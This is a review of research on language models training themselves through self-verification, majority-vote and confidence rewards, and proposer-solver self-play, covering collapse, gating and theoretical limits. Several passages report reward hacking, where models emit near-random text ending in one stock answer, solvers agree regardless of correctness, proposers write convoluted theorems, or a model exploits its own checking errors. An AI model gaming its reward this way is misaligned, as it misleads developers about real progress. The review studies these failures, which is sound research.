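Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a way to measure how much a model could gain from its own verdicts. Let J(f) be the average quality of model f's answers, such as the share that are correct. A model g, which may be f itself, scores those answers, and a filter keeps the ones with high scores. The generation-verification gap is

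gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after filtering by g) − J(f).

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. When it checks its own work, it accepts 32 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. About 57% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, a gap of 17 points. One round of training can add roughly that much if the new model learns to reproduce the accepted answers. If the gap is zero, the model's checking is no better than accepting answers at random.

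Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement. Here the relative gap is 17 points out of a possible 60, or about 0.29.

They sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had the models score them in several ways. The results depended heavily on the task:

- On mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no gap, or a negative one, with nearly every scoring method. When the models explained their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining.
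- On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every model, although the largest got 41% of the questions right. A model that doesn't know a fact is unlikely to recognise it either.
- On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a useful gap. Qwen2-72B solved just 8.8% of the puzzles, but about 26% of the solutions it accepted were right.

The sudoku result shows that a task can be easy to check in principle but too hard for a particular model to check.

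Song and colleagues then ran several rounds of filtering and training on school mathematics, using models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. Part of the smaller models' first-round improvement came only from learning to write answers in the required format.

Over these rounds, pass@k rose when k was small but fell when k was large. The model became more reliable on a single attempt but lost some correct answers that it had produced only rarely. Song and colleagues suggest that it failed to identify those answers as correct and so filtered them out. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review more recent systems and likewise conclude that their improvement consistently levels off.

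### Rewarding agreement

A model can also judge its work without giving an explicit verdict. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a majority vote among the model's answers instead.

1. Draw 16 mathematics problems, without their answers.
2. Have the model write 32 solutions to each.
3. For each problem, find the most common final answer and treat it as correct.
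4. Give a reward of 1 to every solution that reached that answer and 0 to the rest.
5. Update the model with reinforcement learning.
6. Repeat with the updated model, whose answers decide the next vote.

A vote among a model's attempts can pick the right answer even when most attempts are wrong. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer will usually win. Training the model on the winning answer can then teach it to give that answer nearly every time.

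He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this reward does to the answers to a single question. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the current model. If the winning answer has a share p, the best response to the reward is a new share of

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). A single update also raises the odds, but by less. Suppose the winning answer starts with a 60% share and each round doubles its odds.

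| Round | Share of the winning answer | Share of all other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% |

If the winning answer is right, the model's accuracy on this question rises from 60% to 98% in five rounds. If it is wrong, accuracy falls from at most 40% to at most 2%. The reward rises by the same amount in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model is improving. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that the most common answer's share approaches 100% whether or not it is correct.

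### Sharpening

Both cases are examples of sharpening. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), which developed the theory, defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher "self-reward", a score the model computes itself. The score might be the probability the model gives to a whole response.

This can improve a model because of what the paper calls hidden knowledge. A model can easily calculate the probability of a response it has already written, but finding the most probable response is much harder, because there are far too many possibilities to try and the model writes one token at a time. If its most probable responses also tend to be its best, training can make them easier to produce.

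He and colleagues proved that, under majority voting, the model's answers to a question converge on whichever answer won at the start. The proof assumes that the winner never changes and that every update increases its share. They extended the analysis to other intrinsic rewards, including several based on the model's confidence, and concluded that all of them strengthen the model's existing preferences.

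To test this, they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confident answers. After 100 passes, its preferred answer had changed from wrong to right or right to wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, it had just become more certain.

### Early gains and later collapse

Intrinsic rewards can work very well at first. Shafayat and colleagues used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, and tested it on competition problems outside the training set. Its accuracy peaked at about double the starting model's. With two of the three training sets, that peak essentially matched the peak of a model trained on the true answers.

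The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the final level reached by training with true answers, then fell sharply as the reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This is reward hacking, because identical answers always agree and earn the maximum reward.

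Researchers also call this a collapse, but it happens within a single training run, whereas the collapse described earlier develops as each model trains on the previous model's output. The proof by He and colleagues doesn't fully explain it, because it assumes that the winning answer to each question stays the same, and here one stock answer replaced all the winning answers.

He et al. looked for settings that would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five intrinsic rewards, which failed in different ways.

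| Reward | What earns a high score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Being far from undecided about each next token | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Responses became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

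The probability reward favours short responses because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of ten tokens scores about 0.35 and one of twenty scores about 0.12. Averaging over the tokens removes this bias but lets a model raise its score by repeating predictable phrases.

Training with majority voting initially matched or beat training on the true answers. When He and colleagues varied the randomness of sampling, the number of solutions per problem and other settings, nearly every run eventually got worse. Generating more solutions per problem made the collapse come sooner, even though it should make the vote more reliable. With 32 solutions, the run collapsed within 180 updates, while with eight it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 updates,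 or four passes.

The starting model mattered more than these settings. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by update 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about update 200. Another 1.5B model, already fine-tuned on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, did not collapse during its run. Larger models did not reliably last longer, as Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B. He et al. describe eventual collapse as inevitable, which is a strong conclusion given that they tested models of at most 8 billion parameters and one of them lasted the whole run.

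Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that earlier training was decisive. In their main comparison, majority voting helped only models that specialised in mathematics. A general model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 updates. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried.

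They then took a Llama model of a kind that had failed and, before using any reward, continued its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked solutions to 43,500 problems, all with correct final answers. After that, using majority voting as the reward improved the model substantially. Although this reward required no correct answers, it worked because the model had already been trained on many of them.

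The same pattern appears in programming. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested four rewards based on confidence and found that reducing uncertainty helped early on, but longer training risked reinforcing incorrect programs.

Researchers have found ways to delay the collapse. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the model answers both a problem and a rephrased version of it, and the votes on both determine the reward. The vote stayed accurate in runs where the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. However, a model that gave the same answer to every problem would still earn the full reward, although rephrasing makes that strategy harder to discover by chance.

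Repeated training can also go wrong when solutions are checked against the right answers. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5 models on medical exam questions, keeping only solutions that reached the known answer. Repeated rounds of training on these solutions often brought little improvement and could make a model worse.

They found two causes. Most of the surviving solutions were to easy questions, since even the 7-billion-parameter model failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of about 8,300 questions. Many solutions were also repetitive, and training on them made the model less accurate and more long-winded. Results improved when Zhong and colleagues removed repetitive solutions and salvaged failed attempts that had reached the right answer before going wrong. Even a perfect judge of final answers would therefore not be enough to keep a model improving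 on its own solutions.

### How wrong votes can still help

Training a model on its own majority votes sometimes turns a wrong vote into a right one, which should not happen if sharpening only strengthens existing preferences. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates and tested it on hard problems outside the training set. Of the 66 problems where the vote was wrong before training, it was right on 13 afterward, about three times as many as they would expect from sampling new answers without training.

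Their explanation is that each update to the model's shared parameters combines the changes suggested by a batch of problems, here 256. A problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the wrong votes push the parameters in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, while the right votes push in a common direction and add up. The first batch contained 76 problems with a wrong vote, and Wilson and colleagues calculated that the combined update would still make the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

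They also compared random mistakes with systematic ones by corrupting the true rewards. They measured how closely the resulting update matched the uncorrupted one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the score stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same share according to length, penalising long correct solutions and rewarding short incorrect ones, it fell to 0.29. At about 30% it was −0.13, which means the update pointed slightly against the uncorrupted one.

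A wrong vote in a large and varied batch therefore does less harm than the table of doubling odds implies. The table applies to a model that trains on one question alone, or returns to it so often that the error builds up.

This account explains the early gains better than the later collapse. Wilson and colleagues analysed only 20 updates, while the collapses usually came after hundreds. They also found that errors from different updates tended slightly to point the same way. A model that starts giving one stock answer to every question keeps making the same mistake, so its errors don't cancel out.

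Training on true answers also still worked better than training on majority votes. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on majority votes and to 84.5% after training on true answers.

### Checking an answer instead of counting votes

He and colleagues had more lasting success when the model checked each answer. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, for example, 3 × 5 + 7 is a solution. Solutions take trial and error to find but only a little arithmetic to check.

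In one experiment, two Qwen3 models were trained on 4,000 puzzles. The model proposed an expression, then followed instructions to check whether it used every number exactly once and equalled the target, and its verdict was used as the reward. After about 200 updates, the verdicts became much less accurate because the model began to produce expressions that exploited its own checking errors. The verdicts' accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model correctly solved rose throughout. Rewarding confidence worked much less well.

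He and colleagues call this an external reward, because the answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't depend on the model. But the model still did the checking, so it was a fallible judge. The result also depended on the starting model. A version of Qwen3-1.7B already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two sets of checking instructions, while the base version learned with only one of them.

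The check probably resisted collapse because it depended on the puzzle. A stock answer always wins a vote, but a stock expression would fail almost every Countdown puzzle, since the numbers change. The result is encouraging for tasks that break down into simple checks, though a short program could have checked these puzzles perfectly. It is weaker evidence that a model can make harder judgements, such as whether an essay's argument is sound.

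### Where intrinsic rewards are useful

Intrinsic rewards have produced real gains, especially when a model adapts to a small set of problems just before answering them. This method, called test-time training, does not require the correct answers. He et al. applied it to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Model | Vote among 1,024 answers before training | Average single attempt after training |
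|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

If training had only taught the models to give the answer that won the vote before training, the scores in the second column could not be higher than those in the first. What the models learned on one problem must have helped with others, as expected from Wilson and colleagues' account. But these results come from one short exam, and Wilson and colleagues caution that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Shafayat and colleagues found smaller gains when they compared votes before and after test-time training.

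Small datasets also seem to protect against collapse. When He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 updates, the runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Training on 32 problems didn't cause collapse even when almost all the votes were wrong, and it improved results on other tests. He and colleagues suggest the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour much.

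Shafayat and colleagues offer a related explanation. Reinforcement learning compares each solution's reward with the average for that problem. Once all 32 solutions give the same answer, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a small dataset, this soon happens on every problem and training plateaus. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the answers differ, so training keeps pushing the model toward giving the same answer each time.

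Intrinsic rewards can also draw out skills that a model has but uses unreliably, if training stops in time. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding back 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, was enough to identify a good stopping point. This requires few known answers, but it brings them back into the process. They also avoided collapse for three full passes by training only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify from how strongly the votes agreed.

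In a study by He and colleagues, models that took longer to collapse when trained with majority voting also gained more from later training on true answers, so a short run of majority-vote training could help developers choose a starting model. They say this test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse by comparing the model's rewards with the true rewards, which depend on correct answers.

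None of these uses requires improvement to continue indefinitely. Test-time training ends when the answers agree, and drawing out existing skills ends when the model uses them reliably. To improve further, the model would need harder problems, where its votes and verdicts are least likely to be right. Shafayat and colleagues found that collapse came sooner on the harder dataset.

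## Whether a model can set its own problems

A model can't keep improving on a fixed set of problems, because it eventually solves them all or stops making progress on those that remain. Self-play in board games avoids this because the opponent improves too. Researchers have tried to get the same effect in mathematics and programming by training one model as both a proposer, which invents problems, and a solver, which answers them. If the proposer kept pace with the solver, the model would never run out of suitable problems.

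### How the two roles train together

A typical round goes as follows.

1. Propose. The proposer writes a batch of problems, often after seeing some of its earlier ones.
2. Find the answers. A program computes the right answer to each problem, or the solver's most common answer stands in for it.
3. Filter. A data gate decides which problems may enter the training set.
4. Solve. The solver attempts each problem several times.
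5. Reward. The solver earns a reward for right answers, and the proposer earns one for problems of a useful difficulty.
6. Update both roles by reinforcement learning, and repeat.

Difficulty matters because the solver learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all fail. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the proposer a reward of 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, and no reward if s is 0 or 1. A problem solved in one of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125.

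This reward does not depend on why a problem is hard, so a page of pointless arithmetic can earn as much as a problem that requires a new idea.

### Problems with answers that a program computes

In Absolute Zero, one model both proposes and solves tasks, all of which are about Python programs. As the solver, it must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Python runs each proposed program, rejects it if it fails or gives different outputs on two runs, and supplies the right answer. Zhao and colleagues provided only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

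They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised in programming, and tested them on problems that people had written.

| Model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

The 7B model's average over the two subjects was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, although the other models had trained on thousands of human-collected problems. The largest gains were in mathematics, which the self-play tasks did not directly cover. Self-play probably drew out mathematical skills that the models had picked up in pretraining. Scores for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B support this interpretation, since self-play raised its average from 39.8 to 46.8, and the version that its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 46.7 without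 any self-play.

On tasks like those in training, the 3B model levelled off after about 200 updates, while the larger ones kept improving. The proposer's reward mattered fairly little. When Zhao and colleagues asked the current model for tasks without rewarding it for good ones, the average score fell by only 1.4 points. When the model could not see its earlier tasks, its mathematics score fell by 5 points, perhaps because it then proposed less varied tasks.

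### Problems with answers that the solver votes on

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied the idea to mathematics questions without a program to check them. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer earns

1 − 2|p − 1/2|,

less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when five of the ten answers agree. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, a gate keeps those with between three and seven matching answers, and the solver trains to give the majority answer.

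Agreement among the solver's answers is a poor substitute for its success rate. The answers may disagree because a question is hard, but also because it is ambiguous or makes no sense. The gate removes the worst cases, but it can't detect when the majority answer is wrong.

Even so, three rounds raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics tests by about 6.5 points. Questions from an untrained proposer gave roughly a third of that gain. Scores on general reasoning tests also rose, but almost all of that improvement disappeared when Huang and colleagues removed the gate.

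A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round and the 4B model peaked after three, and then both got worse. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on the 4B model for 15 rounds and tested it on 500 held-out problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Round | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
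|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Beneficial sharpening would have made the model more reliable on a single attempt, even if it lost some rare solutions. Both measures fell here, so the model was getting worse at mathematics as well as less varied. Wang and colleagues saw the same rise, plateau and fall in six self-training methods, including Absolute Zero, so a verifier did not prevent the decline in their runs.

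### Checking the problems or checking the answers

Absolute Zero uses Python to select which tasks enter the training set and to determine which answers earn a reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two roles to find out which one keeps training stable.

The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base. The proposer wrote a Python function and an input, and the solver predicted what the program would print. Before training, the solver was right about 14% of the time. The gate admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, anything in a readable format was admitted.

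Pu and colleagues varied the rewards too. The solver's reward depended either on Python's output or on how many of its 16 attempts agreed. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, with failure defined either by Python's output or by the output the proposer had claimed. The researchers also repeated the experiment in a small artificial language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
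|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Python's output | Python's output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Python's output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Python's output | Python's output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Python's output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Python's output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

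(For the small language, its own interpreter took Python's place.)

With the gate on, the model learned to predict Python's output under every reward tested, even when neither reward used the true output. Every reward led to collapse without the gate, which here means that accuracy fell within a single run.

The ungated runs failed for two reasons. First, when the solver was rewarded for agreement, it learned to give matching answers whether or not they were right. Within about 200 updates, its reward was close to the maximum but its true accuracy was close to zero. Second, once the solver had settled on a shared answer, ambiguous tasks earned more reward than clear ones, so low reward did not limit the harm from bad tasks.

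When the solver's reward came from Python's output, the tasks were the problem, because the proposer filled the training set with programs that had no definite output. For example, Python can print a set of words in a different order each time it runs, so a solver can't predict the order and the reward is mostly noise.

Pu and colleagues could tell these two failures apart in the small language. It has 15 operators, such as addition and maximum, and every valid expression always gives the same integer, so tasks can't be ambiguous. Without a gate, solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting accuracy. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, so that failure doesn't depend on the quirks of Python. The test had only 150 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.04. Chance could explain part of the small gains with the gate on, but not the two large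 falls.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep self-play stable and that no reward is enough without one. The second claim fits their Python results well, but the first may not hold for longer runs or other tasks. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 updates, and in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, rewarding agreement led to collapse even on DAPO, whose problems all have definite answers.

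### Why a truthful proposer made things worse

Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner when Python's output determined the proposer's reward than when the proposer's own claims determined it. Pu and colleagues call this counterintuitive result the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

Their explanation is that a proposer scored against the truth writes cleaner and better-structured programs. The solver's attempts agree more easily on these programs, so it more quickly starts giving matching answers regardless of the program. Checking the proposer did not correct the solver, because the solver's own reward still did not depend on whether its answers were correct.

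The observation is better supported than the explanation. Pu and colleagues also say that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with clean tasks causing the fastest collapse. In the small language, the run with the checked proposer ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. The same pair of rewards worked well with the gate on.

### What happens when the gate leaks

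Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the failing programs through the gate, in runs where neither reward used the true output.

| Share of failing programs admitted | Accuracy at predicting output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

Test accuracy barely changed up to 20% and had collapsed by 40%. But at 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks had already risen from 0.16 to 0.44, a warning that a developer watching only the test results would have missed. A broader test that included other kinds of task was even less sensitive, and at 40% the score on it was still slightly above the starting model's.

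They also tried a strict gate for 150 updates followed by a 5% leak, to test whether bad tasks did harm only early in training. By update 500, accuracy was 0.481, against 0.686 with the strict gate throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the run that leaked 5% from the start and lost almost no accuracy. Single runs may vary a good deal, so the exact point at which a leak becomes harmful is uncertain.

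### Running out of suitable problems

Even with the strict gate, the model stopped improving after about 440 updates. It learned quickly for about the first 160, while the proposer was contributing new problems, and then more slowly, mostly by practising on problems already in the pool. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks qualified for the training set.

The solver still got about three in ten test problems wrong, so it had more to learn, but the proposer had mostly stopped producing tasks that were valid, new and of the right difficulty. Loosening the gate to allow leaks of up to 20% left the share of qualifying tasks about the same. That share rose only once the solver had collapsed and easy tasks had become hard for it again.

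Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) builds this into R-Zero's loop by showing the proposer a few human-written examples and training the solver on a mix of human-written and generated problems of medium difficulty. Either approach could supply new ideas, but the loop would no longer be closed if people kept adding problems.

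### Aiming the proposer at unsolved theorems

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, instead blame the proposer. They argue that over long runs it learns to hack its reward by writing convoluted problems rather than instructive ones. To fix this, they give it particular theorems to work towards and add a third role, the Guide, that scores its problems.

They started with 3,323 theorems written in Lean, mostly versions of school, competition and undergraduate problems. All three roles began as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs.

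1. For each target theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler theorem that might help.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every invented theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide, which stays fixed throughout, scores each invented theorem for relevance and clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proves no more than half the time.
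5. The proposer's reward is a difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score.

A theorem's difficulty score is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver never proves it or if it is among the easiest 30% of its batch. The Guide gives up to 5 points for relevance, 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary premises, but gives none if the conclusion is too convoluted. If the solver proves an invented theorem in two of eight attempts, for a difficulty score of 0.75, and the Guide gives it 6 points, its reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, before an adjustment that rescales the rewards in each batch.

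Bailey and colleagues compared self-play with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. They fitted a curve to the share of targets the solver had proved at least once, and estimated that the ceiling for self-play would be 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning. Self-play proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved, but its run was about twice as long.

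After 200 rounds, the 7B model had also proved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did in four attempts at each. But the 7B model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes, while the larger model did no extra training, so the smaller model isn't necessarily the better prover. The result shows that a small model can find proofs that were far beyond it at the start, if it has enough computation and a reliable check.

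### What the Guide contributed

Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

Without the Guide, over 80% of the invented theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The proposer's measured success rose as it produced more theorems that the solver could prove and train on, but these theorems helped less with the targets, which is clear evidence of reward hacking.

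However, leaving out the Guide lowered the estimated ceiling surprisingly little, from 67.1% to 65.5%. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, and this one is 1.6. Both versions clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning.

Showing the proposer an unsolved target mattered much more. When it wrote theorems with neither a target nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The theorems were suitably difficult but did not help prove the targets.

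A proposer that never trained did better than that, but worse than one that trained without the Guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the fixed proposer could write, leaving fewer useful ones. Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof also uses a fixed proposer.

Nothing new entered during the main run, so it meets the definition of a closed loop, but people had already contributed a great deal. The targets came from human mathematics problems, which software had translated into Lean. The researchers also refined the Guide's instructions by hand during a long trial run. They read the invented theorems, looked for flaws and told the Guide to mark down theorems with those flaws. The Guide's ability to recognise bad theorems therefore came partly from people.

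### Four explanations for the plateau

These experiments suggest different reasons why self-play stops helping. A system could have several of these problems at once, but the explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen as the gains stop | What should restart them |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted novelty | Few proposed problems qualify, or new ones resemble old ones | Problems from outside or a more inventive proposer |
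| Hacked proposer reward | Many problems qualify, but training on them no longer helps with other problems | A reward that also measures quality |
| Loss of variety in the solver | The solver always or never solves each problem, so the proposer earns no reward | A training method that keeps the solver's answers varied |
| Too little learnable information | Problems may be new and hard, but contain little structure that this model can absorb | A larger model, more computation per answer, or outside information |

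The number of qualifying problems helps distinguish exhausted novelty from a hacked reward. It fell almost to zero in Pu and colleagues' gated runs, which suggests exhausted novelty. In Bailey and colleagues' run without the Guide, it rose while progress on the targets slowed, which suggests a hacked reward.

To measure novelty, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on the text that self-play produced in each round, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. With R-Zero, the difference reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across the six methods, it fell below a threshold one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below the threshold raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of the accuracy at the best possible stopping time. The measure is useful for deciding when to stop and does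 not require correct answers. However, a large difference does not mean that training is going well, since nonsense is also hard to predict.

Bailey and colleagues tested the third explanation by changing how the solver trained. With CISPO, a common method, the solver's answers quickly became almost identical, so most problems had a success rate of either 0 or 1. The proposer then had almost nothing to learn from, and the estimated ceiling was essentially the same as without a proposer. Their own method, which trains only on proofs of theorems that are hard for the solver, kept the answers varied. But in Wang and colleagues' R-Zero run, variety fell only slightly before accuracy peaked and much more afterwards, so loss of variety may explain the later decline in accuracy better than it explains the plateau.

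Liu, Qi and colleagues offer the broadest explanation in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026). They use epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues' measure of how much structure a limited learner can extract from data. They argue that self-play keeps helping only if each round's data contains more of this structure than the previous round's.

They propose three remedies: the proposer and judge should improve along with the solver, the model should grow or use more computation on each answer, and the system should search for outside information that suits its current abilities. With the third remedy, the system would no longer rely only on data it generates itself.

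Liu and colleagues measured epiplexity on the three kinds of task from Absolute Zero. Stronger proposers produced data with higher epiplexity, and tasks that involved writing a program from examples had more of it than tasks that involved predicting an input or output. As solver size increased, solvers extracted more structure up to a point and then less, which Liu and colleagues attribute to memorisation. During self-play, epiplexity fluctuated sharply instead of rising.

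That last result fits their account, but the experiments were small and did not test whether raising epiplexity would end a plateau. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that structure in the data may be irrelevant to the task. Their explanation could also cover the other three, because repeated problems, convoluted problems and problems that the solver always gets right could all count as offering too little to learn. It is a reasonable way to think about self-play, but it will be hard to prove wrong until someone uses it to predict which run will stall.

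Exhausted novelty has the strongest support so far. It appeared in Pu and colleagues' gated runs and with Bailey and colleagues' fixed proposer, both of which had reliable checks. Reward hacking is also well documented, but correcting it raised the estimated ceiling by only 1.6 points.

### When conjecturing could continue indefinitely

A plateau is avoidable in principle. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives conditions under which the number of theorems a system can prove would grow exponentially.

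They picture all theorems as points in an infinite network. A line joins two theorems if any prover of the kind in use would have a similar chance of proving each of them. The system starts with some theorems whose proofs it knows, and in each round:

1. The proposer picks a known theorem and moves to one of its neighbours at random.
2. The prover attempts the neighbour. Because it can usually prove the first theorem, it has a reasonable chance with this one.
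3. A proof checker confirms any correct proof, and the system discards theorems that remain too hard.
4. The prover trains on the new theorems until it can prove most of them reliably, and its neighbours are then within reach.

Whether this leads to rapid growth depends on the shape of the network. Chen and Li require that, for some fixed number κ, the total number of lines at the theorems in any finite group be at most κ times the number of lines leading out of the group. A line between two theorems in the group counts twice in this total. Under this condition, however much the system has already proved, at least a fixed share of the lines lead to theorems it hasn't proved.

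Let ε be the largest share of its training theorems that the prover fails to learn reliably in a round. If ε is below 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems it can prove after t rounds is, with high probability, at least a constant times

[(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t).

Suppose the network branches like a tree and every theorem has four neighbours, which gives κ = 2. If the prover fails to learn 5% of its theorems, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round, or roughly 27-fold in 20 rounds. If it fails to learn 20%, the formula guarantees no growth. The condition also fails if the theorems form a single chain, because only two links connect any stretch of the chain to the rest, and a random walk mostly revisits theorems it has already reached.

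The theory predicts that growth can continue if mathematics keeps branching and the prover keeps learning nearly everything it trains on. The second requirement is demanding. Chen and Li assume that a prover of a given kind can learn any collection of theorems with known proofs if it has enough examples, but a real model of fixed size might run out of capacity. Liu and colleagues propose this as one cause of a plateau. The theory also assumes that the proposer can always find a theorem's neighbours, but the proposer in Pu and colleagues' experiment eventually found almost nothing suitable.

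Chen and Li point out that even with exponential growth, a system could prove more and more complicated arithmetic statements without learning a new idea. They therefore suggest also counting the theorems that lie within a few steps of the ones a prover knows. Two provers may know equally many theorems, but the one whose theorems are spread across several areas has more new theorems nearby. Chen and Li designed a proposer that favours nearby theorems leading to less crowded parts of the network. It would spread the system's effort more widely. Unlike Bailey and colleagues' proposer, which worked towards targets that people had supplied, it would not aim for any particular theorem.

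## How far checked rewards have carried self-training in games, mathematics and code

Self-training often fails when a fallible judge accepts wrong answers and the system learns from them. A system that trains only on proofs accepted by the proof checker Lean avoids this problem, because Lean rejects false proofs. Systems for mathematics, programming and Go have had checks about as reliable, and their results show what else can limit self-training.

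### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described it in full in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2025).

A Lean proof is a series of commands. Each command finishes the current goal, changes it or splits it into parts. For instance, if the goal is to prove a formula for every whole number, one command splits it into proving the formula for zero and proving that it carries over from each number to the next. A Go player needs only one good move each turn, but every part of a split must be proved, so AlphaProof's search rates a split by its hardest part. AlphaProof also loses a point for each command, which favours short proofs.

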